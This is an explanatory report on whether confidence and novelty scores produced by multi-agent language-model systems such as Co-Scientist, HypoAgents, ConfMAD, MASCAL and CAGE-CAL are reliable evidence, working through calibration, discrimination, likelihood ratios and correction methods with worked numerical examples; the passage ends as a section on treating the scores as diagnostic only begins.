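# Whether confidence and novelty scores from multi-agent AI systems are reliable evidence for their claims

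## What confidence and novelty scores are, and when a score counts as evidence

A multi-agent reasoning system is a program in which several AI agents exchange, criticise, vote on or rank each other's answers before the program returns one result. Each agent is usually a large language model, a statistical model trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Each agent has its own instructions. For example, one proposes ideas and another finds fault with them. The agents often share one underlying model and differ only in their instructions. Researchers have built such systems to answer medical exam questions, predict the properties of molecules and suggest scientific hypotheses.

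Many of these systems attach scores to their output. A confidence score is a number or label for how likely a claim is to be correct ("0.92", "8 out of 10", "high"), and a novelty score is a number or label for how new an idea is relative to existing work. To know whether to trust a confidence score of 0.92, a reader has to know what produced it and how often claims with that score have turned out to be correct. Readers tend to treat such a score like a weather forecaster's 90% chance of rain, but the forecaster has issued thousands of these numbers, and anyone can look up how often it rained.

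### How a claim picks up its numbers

Google's Co-Scientist is a full-sized multi-agent system that runs on the company's Gemini models. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Supervisor agent that takes a scientist's research goal and distributes the work among specialised agents. A Generation agent writes hypotheses, and a Reflection agent reviews them using web search. A Ranking agent ranks the hypotheses in a tournament, and an Evolution agent rewrites them. A Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, and a Meta-review agent draws general lessons that feed back into the next round.

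Most of this reduces to four roles: a proposer, a critic, a judge and a writer of the final report. Suppose the proposer produces the claim that drug D kills leukaemia cells by blocking protein P. (The claim is invented, and so are the numbers attached to it below.)

The first kind of confidence score comes from probabilities that a language model computes as it writes, whether or not anyone asks for a score. The model writes in tokens, which are roughly pieces of words, and at every step it computes a probability for each possible next token. The probabilities of the tokens in "drug D kills leukaemia cells" can therefore serve as a confidence score. Longer sentences are less probable simply because they are longer, so users of this method average over the tokens. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) also subtracts the score that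 the same answer would receive with an empty question, which removes some of the model's general preference for common words. The result still measures how expected the wording was. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. A model can therefore be very uncertain about how to phrase a fact without being uncertain about the fact itself.

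The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, which is called verbalised confidence. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to end its reply with its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, and a short script extracts the number. When the agents cannot reach a majority, the system adopts the answer of the agent that gave the highest number. The scale uses whole numbers because the system's builders think a language model cannot reliably write an accurate decimal. The model generates the score as text, like the rest of the reply, and has no separate mechanism that measures its confidence.

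An agreement score is the fraction of runs that give the same answer. If the proposer runs ten times on the same question and names drug D in eight of the runs, the score is 0.8. The same calculation works for ten different agents. Someone has to decide which answers count as the same. This is easy for a multiple-choice question but much harder for a paragraph about leukaemia, where two runs may name the same drug but disagree about the mechanism.

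The critic reads the claim and may add its own verbalised confidence. Lin and colleagues also describe a hybrid of the methods above, called P(True). The model receives the question and the proposed answer, and the score is the probability it assigns to the word "True" as the next token.

Scores can also come from an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares the output of other models, usually with a rubric in its prompt. *EvoSci* (2026), a system for generating research ideas, has several reviewer agents assess each idea using prompts modelled on the review forms of ICLR and NeurIPS, two large machine-learning conferences. A meta-reviewer agent then merges the reviews into one. A score of 8 from such a judge means that a particular model produced an 8 when given a particular rubric, and the number has no unit outside the form.

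A judge can also compare ideas in pairs, and the system can compute a rating from many such comparisons. The usual method is Elo, which comes from chess. After each match, points move from the loser to the winner, and more points move when the result was unexpected. On the chess scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of matches. The rating is relative to the other ideas in the pool, so the best of a poor batch of hypotheses will still get a high rating. It also reflects the judge's preferences. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that carry out research, call the Elo tournament "a judged-novelty aggregator", meaning that it combines many of a model's opinions without adding any other kind of information.

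Some numbers come from outside the language model. A program can run the proposed code and time it, or a statistical test can compare the claim with a data set. FunSearch, a mathematical search system that Ding and colleagues discuss, accepts a program written by a model only after a separate evaluator has run it and measured the result. In the leukaemia example, the counterpart would be a simulation of how tightly drug D binds to protein P. The simulation has its own weaknesses, since binding in a simulation does not show that the drug kills cells, but scientists can study those weaknesses without studying the language model.

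You can't always tell from a score's label which of these it is. *LipoAgent* (2026), a multi-agent system for designing lipids, computes "confidence" from the spread of a predicted distribution over ten efficiency classes. It divides the distribution's entropy, a standard measure of spread, by the largest entropy possible with ten classes, and subtracts the result from one. Predictions above a threshold are accepted without further checking, and the rest go to a verifier agent. If a prediction is split evenly between two of the ten classes, its entropy is log 2 and the maximum is log 10, so its confidence is 1 − 0.301, or about 0.70, even though the model gives each class only a 50% chance. The score is a reasonable measure of how concentrated the distribution is, but the name "confidence" could lead readers to mistake it for a 70% chance of being right.

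### From several numbers to one

The claim about drug D may have half a dozen scores from different agents by the time it reaches the report writer, but the reader usually sees only one. System designers have chosen different rules for reducing these scores to one.

The plainest rule is an average. Kulkarni, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Hypothesis Generation and Validation*, a survey of methods for generating and testing hypotheses with language models, give this formula for systems in which several agents evaluate a hypothesis:

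Validation confidence = (sum of the agents' confidence scores) ÷ (number of agents)

The validation confidence appears alongside a "consensus score", the number of agents in agreement divided by the total number of agents. The term "validation" overstates what the first score does, because it is a mean of the agents' own scores and its formula includes no separate check of whether the hypothesis is true. The mean is useful as evidence only to the extent that the scores behind it have a record of being accurate. If each agent habitually gives a score of 0.9, the validation confidence is 0.9 for good and bad hypotheses alike.

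Other rules are more elaborate. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) describes a system in which specialist agents answer multiple-choice medical questions and each answer gets a score. When all the specialists choose the same option, the final confidence is the highest of their scores. When they differ, the system takes the scores of those who chose the winning option and computes a weighted average of their mean and their minimum. The weight on the mean is the winning option's share of the vote. If three specialists agree with scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the final confidence is 0.90. If a fourth dissents, the vote share is 0.75 and the final confidence falls to 0.75 × 0.733 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.70.

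Elahi and colleagues study a rule with a basis in probability theory. They convert each confidence to odds and, when two agents agree, multiply the odds. If the agents were independent sources this would be the right calculation; since agents that read each other's arguments are not, they go on to apply a discount. Here is what the undiscounted rule and the others make of the same input, two agents who agree on an answer with confidences of 0.70 and 0.90:

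| Rule for combining | Reported score |
|---|---|
| Mean of the agents' confidences | 0.80 |
| Highest confidence, when all agree | 0.90 |
| Multiplied odds, assuming independence | 0.95 |
| Share of agents in agreement | 1.00 |

The claim is the same in every row. A reader who sees "0.95" in one system's report and "0.80" in another's has no reason yet to think the first claim is better supported.

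A claim may also depend on a chain of steps, each with its own score. For example, drug D has to block protein P, and protein P has to matter to leukaemia cells. Lin and colleagues use a coin to show why multiplying the two confidences can give the wrong answer, even if each step's score is perfectly accurate on average. Suppose both steps succeed when the same fair coin lands heads. Each step has a 50% chance, so the product is 25%, but the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the product is still 25%, but the two can never succeed together. The step scores contain no information about how the steps depend on each other, so no formula that uses only those scores can recover the chance that both succeed.

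*Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (Duan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes HypoAgents, a system that generates research hypotheses in machine learning and combines their novelty and confidence scores in one calculation. The paper includes the prompts. The novelty prompt instructs a language model to act as a professor in the field and rate a hypothesis from 0 to 1, where 0 is common knowledge, 0.5 is a moderate extension of what is known, and 1 is a new perspective or approach. It defines novelty relative to existing knowledge, but says this background can be inferred from the field and "does not rely on specific documentary evidence", so the model can score a hypothesis without looking anything up. A score of 0.8 is therefore the model's estimate, based on its training, of how unfamiliar the hypothesis is. Nothing in the procedure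 would find a recent paper with the same idea.

The system then combines the novelty score with scores for relevance and feasibility in a weighted sum. It divides each hypothesis's sum by the total over all hypotheses to get that hypothesis's initial "belief". Next it retrieves passages from a collection of papers for each hypothesis, and a language model estimates, from 0 to 1, how probable each passage would be if the hypothesis were true. A second query checks whether the passage contains a matching method, and passages that fail count as zero. The system multiplies each hypothesis's belief by the average of its estimates, then rescales the results so that all beliefs again sum to one. It repeats this cycle, rewriting the most uncertain hypotheses in between.

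This has the form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, but the inputs are different. Novelty raises the starting belief, although being unusual does not make an idea more likely to be true. In a textbook application, all the hypotheses are tested against the same evidence, while here each is tested against passages that the system retrieved with that hypothesis as part of the query. The beliefs must also sum to one, so five hypotheses have an average belief of 0.2 whether they are all excellent or all worthless. In a worked case, Duan and colleagues report a belief value of 0.437 for a hypothesis about adapting language models to rare facts, and explain the scale as running from certainly false to certainly true. By their formula, however, 0.437 is the hypothesis's share of a fixed total divided among it and its competitors.

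The published evaluation tracks the average Elo rating of the hypotheses and the entropy of the beliefs over 100 research questions. A language model judged the comparisons behind the ratings. After twelve rounds, the average rating had risen by 116.3 points and was 17.8 points above that of the abstracts of real papers on the same questions. On the chess scale, a lead of 17.8 points would mean winning about 53% of comparisons. Entropy had fallen by 0.92, which means belief had become concentrated on fewer hypotheses, but it would also fall if the system were settling on the wrong ones. To find out whether a hypothesis with a belief of 0.8 is more likely to be correct than one with a belief of 0.2, someone would have to test hypotheses with both values and count how many hold up.

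### Calibration, discrimination and the likelihood ratio

Such counts can show how well a score is calibrated and how well it discriminates. A score is calibrated if, among all claims with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* turn out correct. For example, 70 of every 100 claims marked 0.7 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of claims, so a single false claim marked 0.7 neither confirms nor refutes it. Discrimination is how well the score separates correct claims from incorrect ones, whatever its numerical level. A system that marks every correct claim 0.31 and every incorrect one 0.30 discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

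The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between mean score and observed accuracy across groups of claims with similar scores, weighted by group size. Zero is ideal, though the result depends somewhat on how the groups are drawn, as Lin and colleagues warn. The common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

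The Brier score covers both. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, and lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the score and the observed accuracy in each group. A lower value is better, despite the name, and zero means perfect calibration. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the base rate, which is the share of all claims that are correct. It is large when the scores sort the claims into groups with very different accuracy. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the claims and not on their scores.

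An example shows how much these measures can differ. In a set of 100 claims, 60 are true. System X gives every claim a confidence of 60%. System Y gives 90% to 50 of the claims, of which 40 are true, and 70% to the other 50, of which 20 are true.

| Measure | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.05 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.25 |
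| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.71 |

System X is perfectly calibrated because it scores its claims at 60% and 60% of them are true, but its scores add no information about any particular claim beyond the base rate. System Y is overconfident in both groups, by 10 points where it gives 90% and by 30 where it gives 70%, so its ECE is 0.20. Its Brier score is also slightly worse than X's. Someone choosing between the systems by either ECE or Brier score would pick X.

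That would be the wrong choice for a reader judging a single claim. Evidence for a claim is something that appears more often when such claims are true than when they are false, and the likelihood ratio measures how much more often. System Y gave a score of 90% to 40 of the 60 true claims (66.7%) and to 10 of the 40 false ones (25%), so the likelihood ratio of its 90% score is 66.7 ÷ 25, or about 2.67. By Bayes' theorem, the reader multiplies their prior odds by this ratio. A base rate of 60% gives prior odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. System X gave 60% to every claim, true or false, so the likelihood ratio of its score is 1 and the odds don't change.

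On this record, a 70% score from Y is evidence against a claim, even though it sounds like a qualified endorsement. Y gave that score to a third of the true claims and three quarters of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.44, which lowers the probability that a claim is true from 60% to 40%. A reader who took the score at face value would raise their estimate when they should lower it. Y's scores are still informative, because someone who knew the record could replace every 90% with 80% and every 70% with 40%. On these 100 claims, the ECE would then be zero and the Brier score 0.20, well below X's 0.24. The same correction isn't possible for X, because it gives every claim the same score.

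A score is therefore evidence only to the extent that its record on comparable claims is known. From "90%" alone, a reader can't tell whether the score came from Y or from a system that writes 90% on everything. Experience with similar systems may help, but it is weaker evidence than the score's own record, and it gets weaker the less similar those systems are.

How much weaker the evidence is depends on how the two settings differ, and a difference in base rate is the easiest to overlook. Suppose that system Y moves from claims of which 60% are true to speculative hypotheses of which 10% are true and, optimistically, that the likelihood ratio of its "90%" score stays at 2.67. The starting odds are now 1 to 9, so a score of 90% implies only about a 23% probability that a hypothesis is true. The score still separates true claims from false ones as well as before, but it overstates the probability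 by 67 percentage points. In practice the likelihood ratio may change too, because telling true biological hypotheses from false ones is a different task from answering exam questions, and because a new model or a reworded prompt in effect produces a new score.

How much evidence a score provides also depends on what the reader already knows. The likelihood ratio above applies to someone who knows only the base rate. A specialist who has read the argument for drug D and found a flaw in it may learn less from the score. If the critic agent lowered its score because of the same flaw, the specialist should not count that flaw twice.

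### Why novelty is harder

The claim that drug D kills leukaemia cells can be settled by putting the drug on the cells and seeing whether they die. The calculations above need an outcome like this for each claim in the record. It is not obvious what outcome would settle whether "novelty 8 out of 10" is right, so people have to choose one before they can check the score.

Two cases from Co-Scientist show that this choice matters. The system proposed the compound KIRA6 as a treatment for acute myeloid leukaemia. KIRA6 blocks the protein IRE1α, which researchers had already explored as a target in this disease, though not with this compound. Co-Scientist's own review rated the novelty as moderate, and Gottweis and colleagues take this as a sign that the system is reasonably well calibrated about novelty. The idea was new if novelty means that no one had published this compound for this disease,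 but not if it means that no one had thought of attacking this target. "Moderate" seems a sensible summary of those two answers, but it cannot show calibration in the sense defined above, which requires comparing many ratings with a fixed outcome.

In the other case, biologists asked Co-Scientist how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer in their laboratory but had not yet published it. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding, so it was new relative to the published literature even though the biologists already knew it. The right standard for novelty depends on the purpose. A patent examiner cares about what is public, while a funder wants to avoid paying for a discovery that someone has already made.

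One possible outcome to check a novelty score against is prior art, meaning earlier work that already contains the idea or one of its contributions. The score is then a prediction about what a thorough search would find. This is the most factual check available, but its results are not equally conclusive. A single earlier paper shows that the idea is not new, while an empty search may only mean that the search was poor or that the earlier author used other words. Someone must also decide how similar earlier work has to be to count. Gottweis and colleagues asked their human experts whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had published the hypothesis in any form, and their rubric places minor modifications of existing proposals lower. The rating therefore depends a good deal on what the expert has read and considers minor.

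That rubric makes the expert's opinion the outcome, which is the most common alternative. *BioDisco* (2025), a system for biomedical hypotheses, had human specialists rate its output from 1 to 5 for novelty and three other qualities, using the same scale descriptions as its LLM evaluators. This is good practice because differences in wording might otherwise cause people and models to disagree. The specialists could also state their confidence in their ratings and skip any they did not wish to give. An LLM score that tracks such ratings predicts what specialists will think. If the specialists have missed an earlier paper, the score can match their ratings perfectly and both will be wrong about the literature.

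Another option is to wait and see whether later papers contain the system's hypotheses, or to simulate the wait by hiding literature published after a certain date, having the system propose hypotheses from earlier work, and checking for them in the hidden papers. Ding and colleagues consider this kind of test, which BioDisco also uses, the strongest signal among systems that build hypotheses from graphs of existing knowledge. They distinguish "novelty-as-judged", where a model or a person finds an idea new, from "novelty-as-valid", where the idea is new and also holds up. The test provides some evidence of the second, but only for ideas that someone else later had. A hypothesis with no counterpart in the later papers may be worthless or the most original in the batch, and it gets the same score either way.

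Validity matters because a wrong idea can easily be new. Hardly anyone has proposed that moonlight causes leukaemia, so a score that measured only distance from the literature would rate that idea highly. Users of a novelty score generally want ideas that are both absent from earlier work and worth pursuing, and each condition needs its own outcome to check the score against. HypoAgents uses both novelty and feasibility to set the same initial belief, so a reader cannot tell which of them raised it.

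Unlike a confidence score of 0.8, a novelty score of 0.8 is not a predicted frequency unless the system's designers have defined what should happen in eight cases out of ten. If they define the score as the probability that a search finds no prior art, then calibration, ECE and the Brier score all apply. Without such a definition, one can still test discrimination, which is whether ideas with high scores turn out to be newer more often than ideas with low scores, provided there is an outcome to judge newness by.

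Of the 24 working research systems whose papers Ding and colleagues read in full, only 38% reported any method for verifying novelty. This figure is approximate because the two people who coded the papers agreed less often about novelty than about simpler matters, such as whether the code was public. Ding and colleagues find that none of the existing checks gives an answer for a hypothesis that is new in the fullest sense, with no later paper to match and no data yet, and the only way to get one is to do the research.

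## The case for using the scores as evidence once they are calibrated

Supporters of using confidence scores as evidence agree that the raw numbers are usually too high, but they argue that a known bias can be corrected. A cook can still use a kitchen scale that reads 50 grams heavy by subtracting 50 grams. Similarly, System Y from the first section was overconfident, but a reader who knew its record could correct its scores. Discarding the scores would mean ignoring a real difference between its two groups of claims.

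Designers of some multi-agent systems also need a way to decide which answers a person should check, since checking all of them would defeat the purpose of automating the work. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, point to code review and clinical triage, where a high-confidence answer may go straight through and a low-confidence one may go to a person. On this view, a bad score should be corrected through calibration.

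### Correcting the level of a score

The usual corrections are older than language models. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, use three of them. Platt scaling takes claims with known outcomes and fits a curve to them:

corrected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A × raw score + B))

A and B are the two numbers that make the curve best match the outcomes. For system Y, A = 8.96 and B = −6.68 turn a raw 0.9 into 0.80 and a raw 0.7 into 0.40. The curve also covers scores that Y has not yet given, so a raw 0.8 would become 0.62.

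Histogram binning groups past claims by score, without fitting a curve, and replaces each new score with the fraction of claims in the matching group that were correct. It works badly when a group holds few claims. Temperature scaling applies only to scores built from token probabilities. It divides all the model's internal token scores by one constant before the model turns them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes all the model's predictions appear less certain.

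Platt scaling changes the values of the scores but keeps their order as long as A is positive. Huang and colleagues applied it to the vote share, their name for the agreement score of panels of up to 20 agents. Over five benchmarks, the average ECE fell from 0.180 to 0.082, so the vote share matched actual accuracy more closely. The AUROC stayed at 0.728, so the vote share was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

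### What confidence could add to a debate

Confidence scores might also help the agents themselves. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finding by Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues that, in a simple model of debate among identical agents, talking does not make the group more likely to be right.

In the model, each agent keeps a count for each possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total. Suppose every agent starts with 3 counts for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. Five such agents answer, and each then adds all five answers to its counts. On average three of the five are correct, which brings the correct answer to 6 counts out of 10 and leaves the probability at 0.6. In a single debate, the correct answer could rise to 8 out of 10 if all five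 agents are right, or fall to 4 out of 10 if only one is. Averaged over many debates, however, the probability stays at 0.6 after every round, a property that makes the process a martingale.

The model leaves out the fact that real agents also read each other's reasoning and may notice a mistake, but it still fits the measurements fairly well. When Zhu and colleagues ran ordinary debates among five copies of a small language model, the debates did worse than a plain majority vote in 11 of 16 comparisons.

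The first change is to sample ten answers before the debate starts and pick five that include as many different ones as possible. With Qwen-2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates in which at least one agent started with the correct answer from 79% to 91%, and with Llama-3.1-8B from 74% to 90%. The proof that this helps assumes that more distinct answers never lower the chance of success, which isn't obviously true. If eight of the ten samples are correct and the other two are wrong in different ways, the selection keeps both wrong answers, and the correct share falls from 80% to 60%. In the ordinary debates, the correlation between starting diversity and the gain from debating was positive but tiny, at 0.07 for one model and 0.02 for the other.

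The second change is to weight each answer by the confidence behind it. Suppose three agents give the correct answer with confidence 0.8 and two give the wrong one with confidence 0.4. The correct answer gains 2.4 counts and the wrong one 0.8, so the correct answer now has 5.4 of 8.2 counts, or 0.66. Zhu and colleagues prove that the probability of the correct answer now rises on average, provided that confidence tends to be higher on correct answers. The proof assumes this discrimination but doesn't need calibration, so halving every confidence would slow the rise without stopping it. If the agents were more confident in their wrong answers, the same weighting would make the correct answer less likely on average.

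To make the condition hold, Zhu and colleagues train the agents. After each answer, the agent receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be the case. An agent that is right 70% of the time earns −0.61 on average by saying 0.7, −0.76 by saying 0.9 and −0.69 by saying 0.5, so honesty pays best. A further round of training rewards correct answers after reading the others' answers and confidences. On hard questions, training cut Qwen's ECE from 0.217 to 0.153 and raised its AUROC from 0.576 to 0.754, while its accuracy barely moved. (The paper also gives a Brier score of 0.046, which is too low to be compatible with that AUROC and 58% accuracy if outcomes are simply right or wrong, so it presumably rests on some other definition of the outcome.)

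With both changes, the system beat majority voting in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points. It is less clear how much of that gain is due to confidence. Zhu and colleagues also trained agents to pick the best answer without rewarding calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions not used in training, Llama scored 29.0% with majority voting, 35.0% with diverse answers and this training, and 35.2% with diverse answers and confidence. Confidence made more difference elsewhere, such as on the professional medicine questions, where the same two systems scored 79.7% and 84.2%.

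### Debates between different models

The agents in those debates were copies of one model. In ConfMAD, the system built by Lin and Hooi, two different models debate. Confidence scores have another use there, because one model may have the correct answer when the other doesn't, and the scores can signal this. In ordinary debates on two of the benchmarks, when only one model started with the correct answer, the pair ended up agreeing on it less than half the time.

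ConfMAD tries two measures of an agent's confidence. The first is a score from 0 to 100 that the agent outputs. The second multiplies the probabilities of the n tokens in the final answer, then takes the nth root to adjust for length. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and its cube root is 0.71. The system corrects each score with a curve or table that Lin and Hooi fitted beforehand on separate questions from the same dataset. It then shows the corrected score to the other agent, with an instruction to pay special attention to it. After three rounds, the system selects the more confident agent's answer.

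The table gives accuracy in percent for stated confidence. GPT-4o-mini was one debater throughout. BIGGSM contains long calculations, BBH has a mix of reasoning puzzles, MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, and MATH has competition problems.

| Benchmark | Other debater | Better model alone | Debate without confidence | Raw confidence | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGGSM | Llama-3.1-70B | 62.8 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 65.5 |
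| BIGGSM | Phi-4 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 70.8 | 73.0 |
| BBH | Llama-3.1-70B | 71.8 | 73.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| BBH | Phi-4 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-70B | 82.0 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| MMLU | Phi-4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-70B | 60.0 | 69.3 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
| MATH | Phi-4 | 73.0 | 75.5 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

Corrected confidence beat debate without confidence in every row, by 3 to 5 points. Outside BIGGSM, though, raw confidence already gave at least half of the gain, and on MATH the correction added nothing. Part of the gain also comes from how the debate ends. Without confidence, the system picks one agent at random when the two still disagree, so choosing the more confident agent only has to be more accurate than a random choice. This can't explain the whole gain, because the individual models improved too. Llama's own final answers on BBH went from 69.3%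 correct to 75.0%.

The correction mattered more for token probabilities. On MMLU with Phi-4, debates with the raw scores reached 80.1% accuracy, slightly worse than debates without scores, and Platt scaling raised this to 83.5%. Lin and Hooi looked at the cases where one model was right, the other was wrong, and the two models' scores differed. After one round of debate, the correct model had the higher score in only 27% of these cases with raw scores, compared with 57% with Platt scaling. A correction that keeps each model's own scores in the same order can still change which model looks more confident, because it puts both models' scores on a common scale. Histogram binning gave inconsistent results and sometimes did worse than using no confidence scores.

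The agents also agreed more often, with the rate of consensus rising by around 11% on MMLU with Llama. In most settings, both agents also ended on the correct answer more often, which suggests that the added agreement was not simply the less confident agent giving in. Lin and Hooi did not test whether a correction fitted on one dataset works on another.

### Passing confidence along a chain of agents

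In many multi-agent systems, one agent builds on another's result. To find where a film's director was born, for example, one agent might look up the director and pass the name to a second agent, which looks up the birthplace. If the name is wrong, the second agent's work is wasted. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MASCAL, a method that trains the first agent to attach a probability to its answer and the second to use that probability.

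After answering, the agent writes a short analysis of how reliable its answer is. The system then compares the model's internal scores for two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and converts the difference into a probability. Because the model doesn't write the probability as a number, training can adjust it directly when it doesn't match the outcome. Once the first agent is trained, Fan and colleagues freeze it and train the second on its actual reports, including the wrong ones. To find where the second agent uses the confidence value, they hide it and check which words in the agent's output become more or less likely. Training then puts more weight on those words.

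On questions that require several searches, this two-agent system got 59.0% right. The same arrangement trained without confidence got 47.5%, which was worse than a single trained agent at 50.5%. When Fan and colleagues replaced the first agent's confidence with random numbers, accuracy fell to 49.3%, which shows that the second agent was relying on it. In another arrangement, where two agents report to a third, removing the part of training that calibrates the probability lowered accuracy to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of a system that passes no confidence. Calibration is therefore important, because an agent that trusts bad scores can do worse than one that has none.

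The final answer also has a probability. In four test settings, the 20% of answers with the highest confidence were 86% to 97% correct, well above the accuracy over all answers. This makes the score useful to someone who can leave most questions unanswered.

The scores held up only partly on longer chains. Fan and colleagues trained the agents on questions needing two steps, then tested them on questions needing four. The AUROC was still 0.76, but accuracy was only 20.2%. The Brier score was 0.174, which is worse than the 0.161 that would have come from giving every answer a 20% probability. The scores still ranked the answers usefully, but their overall level no longer fitted the harder questions, so they would need recalibrating.

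In the same paper, Fan and colleagues also tested two earlier methods, ConfMAD and one they call DMAD. The latter appears to be Zhu and colleagues' method, since their code has this name. In a task where one agent reviews another's answer, the final confidence from both methods had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.58, barely above chance.

### Calibrating the group as a whole

The methods described so far improve the scores of individual agents. CAGE-CAL, by Huang and colleagues, leaves the agents unchanged and estimates how much evidence their agreement provides. It starts from two ways a vote share can mislead.

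Huang and colleagues describe two opposite problems with using vote share as a measure of confidence. They call the first diversity-induced under-confidence. If 9 of 20 agents answer 42 and the other 11 give 11 different numbers, the vote share is only 0.45, but 42 is probably right. They found this pattern on school mathematics problems when the agents worked independently. The second is communication-induced over-confidence, where agents talk each other into the same wrong answer. It was worst on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, when the agents answered in a chain and each saw all earlier answers. Nearly a third of the agents that were right on their own became wrong in the chain.

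CAGE-CAL therefore compares two versions of the same panel, one in which the agents communicated and one in which they answered alone. It represents each version as a graph, with a point for each agent. Links show who could see whom and which agents tend to be right or wrong together on similar questions. Further links join groups of agents that share an underlying model, a style of prompt or an answer. A neural network condenses each graph into a list of numbers, and the difference between the two lists reflects how communication changed the panel. The network uses this information to estimate the probability that the most popular answer is correct, which it learns to do from questions with known answers.

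The average ECE was 0.056, compared with 0.082 for the vote share after Platt scaling, and the AUROC rose from 0.728 to 0.836, an improvement that rescaling alone could not produce. Most of the improvement remained in a fairly demanding test. When Huang and colleagues left one pattern of communication out of training and tested on it, the AUROC was 0.822 and the ECE 0.066. Asking a language model to read the panel's answers and estimate the probability gave an ECE of 0.225 to 0.238, worse than the uncorrected vote share.

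However, the test questions always came from the same five benchmarks as the training questions. The network receives the benchmark's name as an input, and a final correction is fitted to each benchmark separately. Some of what the network has learned may be which kinds of question the panel tends to get wrong. That is legitimate information, but it would help little with a new kind of question.

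### A large gain in calibration with little discrimination

*Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* tries to calibrate scores without any known answers. Before its system, MARC, combines the scores of four specialist agents as described in the first section, it tests each specialist's reasoning for consistency. The model draws four factual questions from the specialist's explanation and answers them twice, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. MARC then multiplies the specialist's stated confidence by the fraction of questions on which the two answers match. A specialist that states a confidence of 0.9 and has matching answers on two of the four questions gets 0.45.

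On 250 exam questions, chosen mostly because the specialists disagreed about them, the ECE fell 74%, from 0.355 for a single specialist to 0.091. Accuracy was 59.2%. The AUROC rose only from 0.574 to 0.630, and the 95% intervals overlap because there were so few questions.

Calibration mainly protects readers from badly inflated confidence scores. The single specialist's average confidence was about 90%, but only 54% of its answers were correct, while MARC's average confidence was 57% and 59% of its answers were correct. But a low ECE is little help in judging any one answer, as with system X. With an AUROC of 0.630, if the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width, about 68% of the higher-scoring half of the answers would be correct, compared with about 50% of the lower-scoring half. That difference is enough to decide which answers to check first, but far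 from enough to justify accepting an answer unchecked.

How well the scores match accuracy also seems to depend partly on luck. On four sets of questions, MARC's average confidence stayed between 0.55 and 0.57, while its accuracy ranged from 44% to 59%. The ECE was below 0.1 on the two sets where accuracy was close to average confidence, and 0.176 and 0.237 on the other two. A consistency check can lower inflated scores, but it cannot set them at the right level without some information about how often the answers are correct.

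### The same argument for novelty

A similar case can be made for novelty scores based on a literature search. The novelty prompt in HypoAgents allowed the model to score an idea from memory. A grounded system would instead retrieve the closest papers, compare the idea with each of them, and lower the score for each contribution they already contain. Supporters can argue that such a score depends on something outside the model, that readers can open the cited papers and disagree, and that its errors can be corrected. For example, if people searched thoroughly for prior art on a few hundred scored ideas and found none for 60% of those that scored 8, then an 8 would mean a 60% chance that such a search finds none. Later sections cover how well existing checkers do this.

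### Where the outcomes come from

The case for using either confidence or novelty scores depends on having outcome data from comparable claims. Platt scaling needs outcomes to fit A and B, and CAGE-CAL used 300 training questions from each benchmark. Zhu and colleagues trained agents on thousands of questions with answer keys, as did Fan and colleagues. The claims have to be comparable in kind, in difficulty and in the system that made them, as the four-step questions showed.

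Exam questions come with answers, so calibration data are easy to collect. For the claim that drug D kills leukaemia cells, the comparable claims would be the same system's earlier hypotheses about similar drugs, and checking each one would take a laboratory experiment. The record would also have to include hypotheses with low scores, which a laboratory has little reason to test.

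## The case for treating the scores as diagnostic only

Records like this are scarce in science, so critics of the scores conclude that readers should use them only diagnostically, as information about the system that helps them sort results, find faults or decide what to check. They object to authoritative use, which means accepting or rejecting a claim because of its score.

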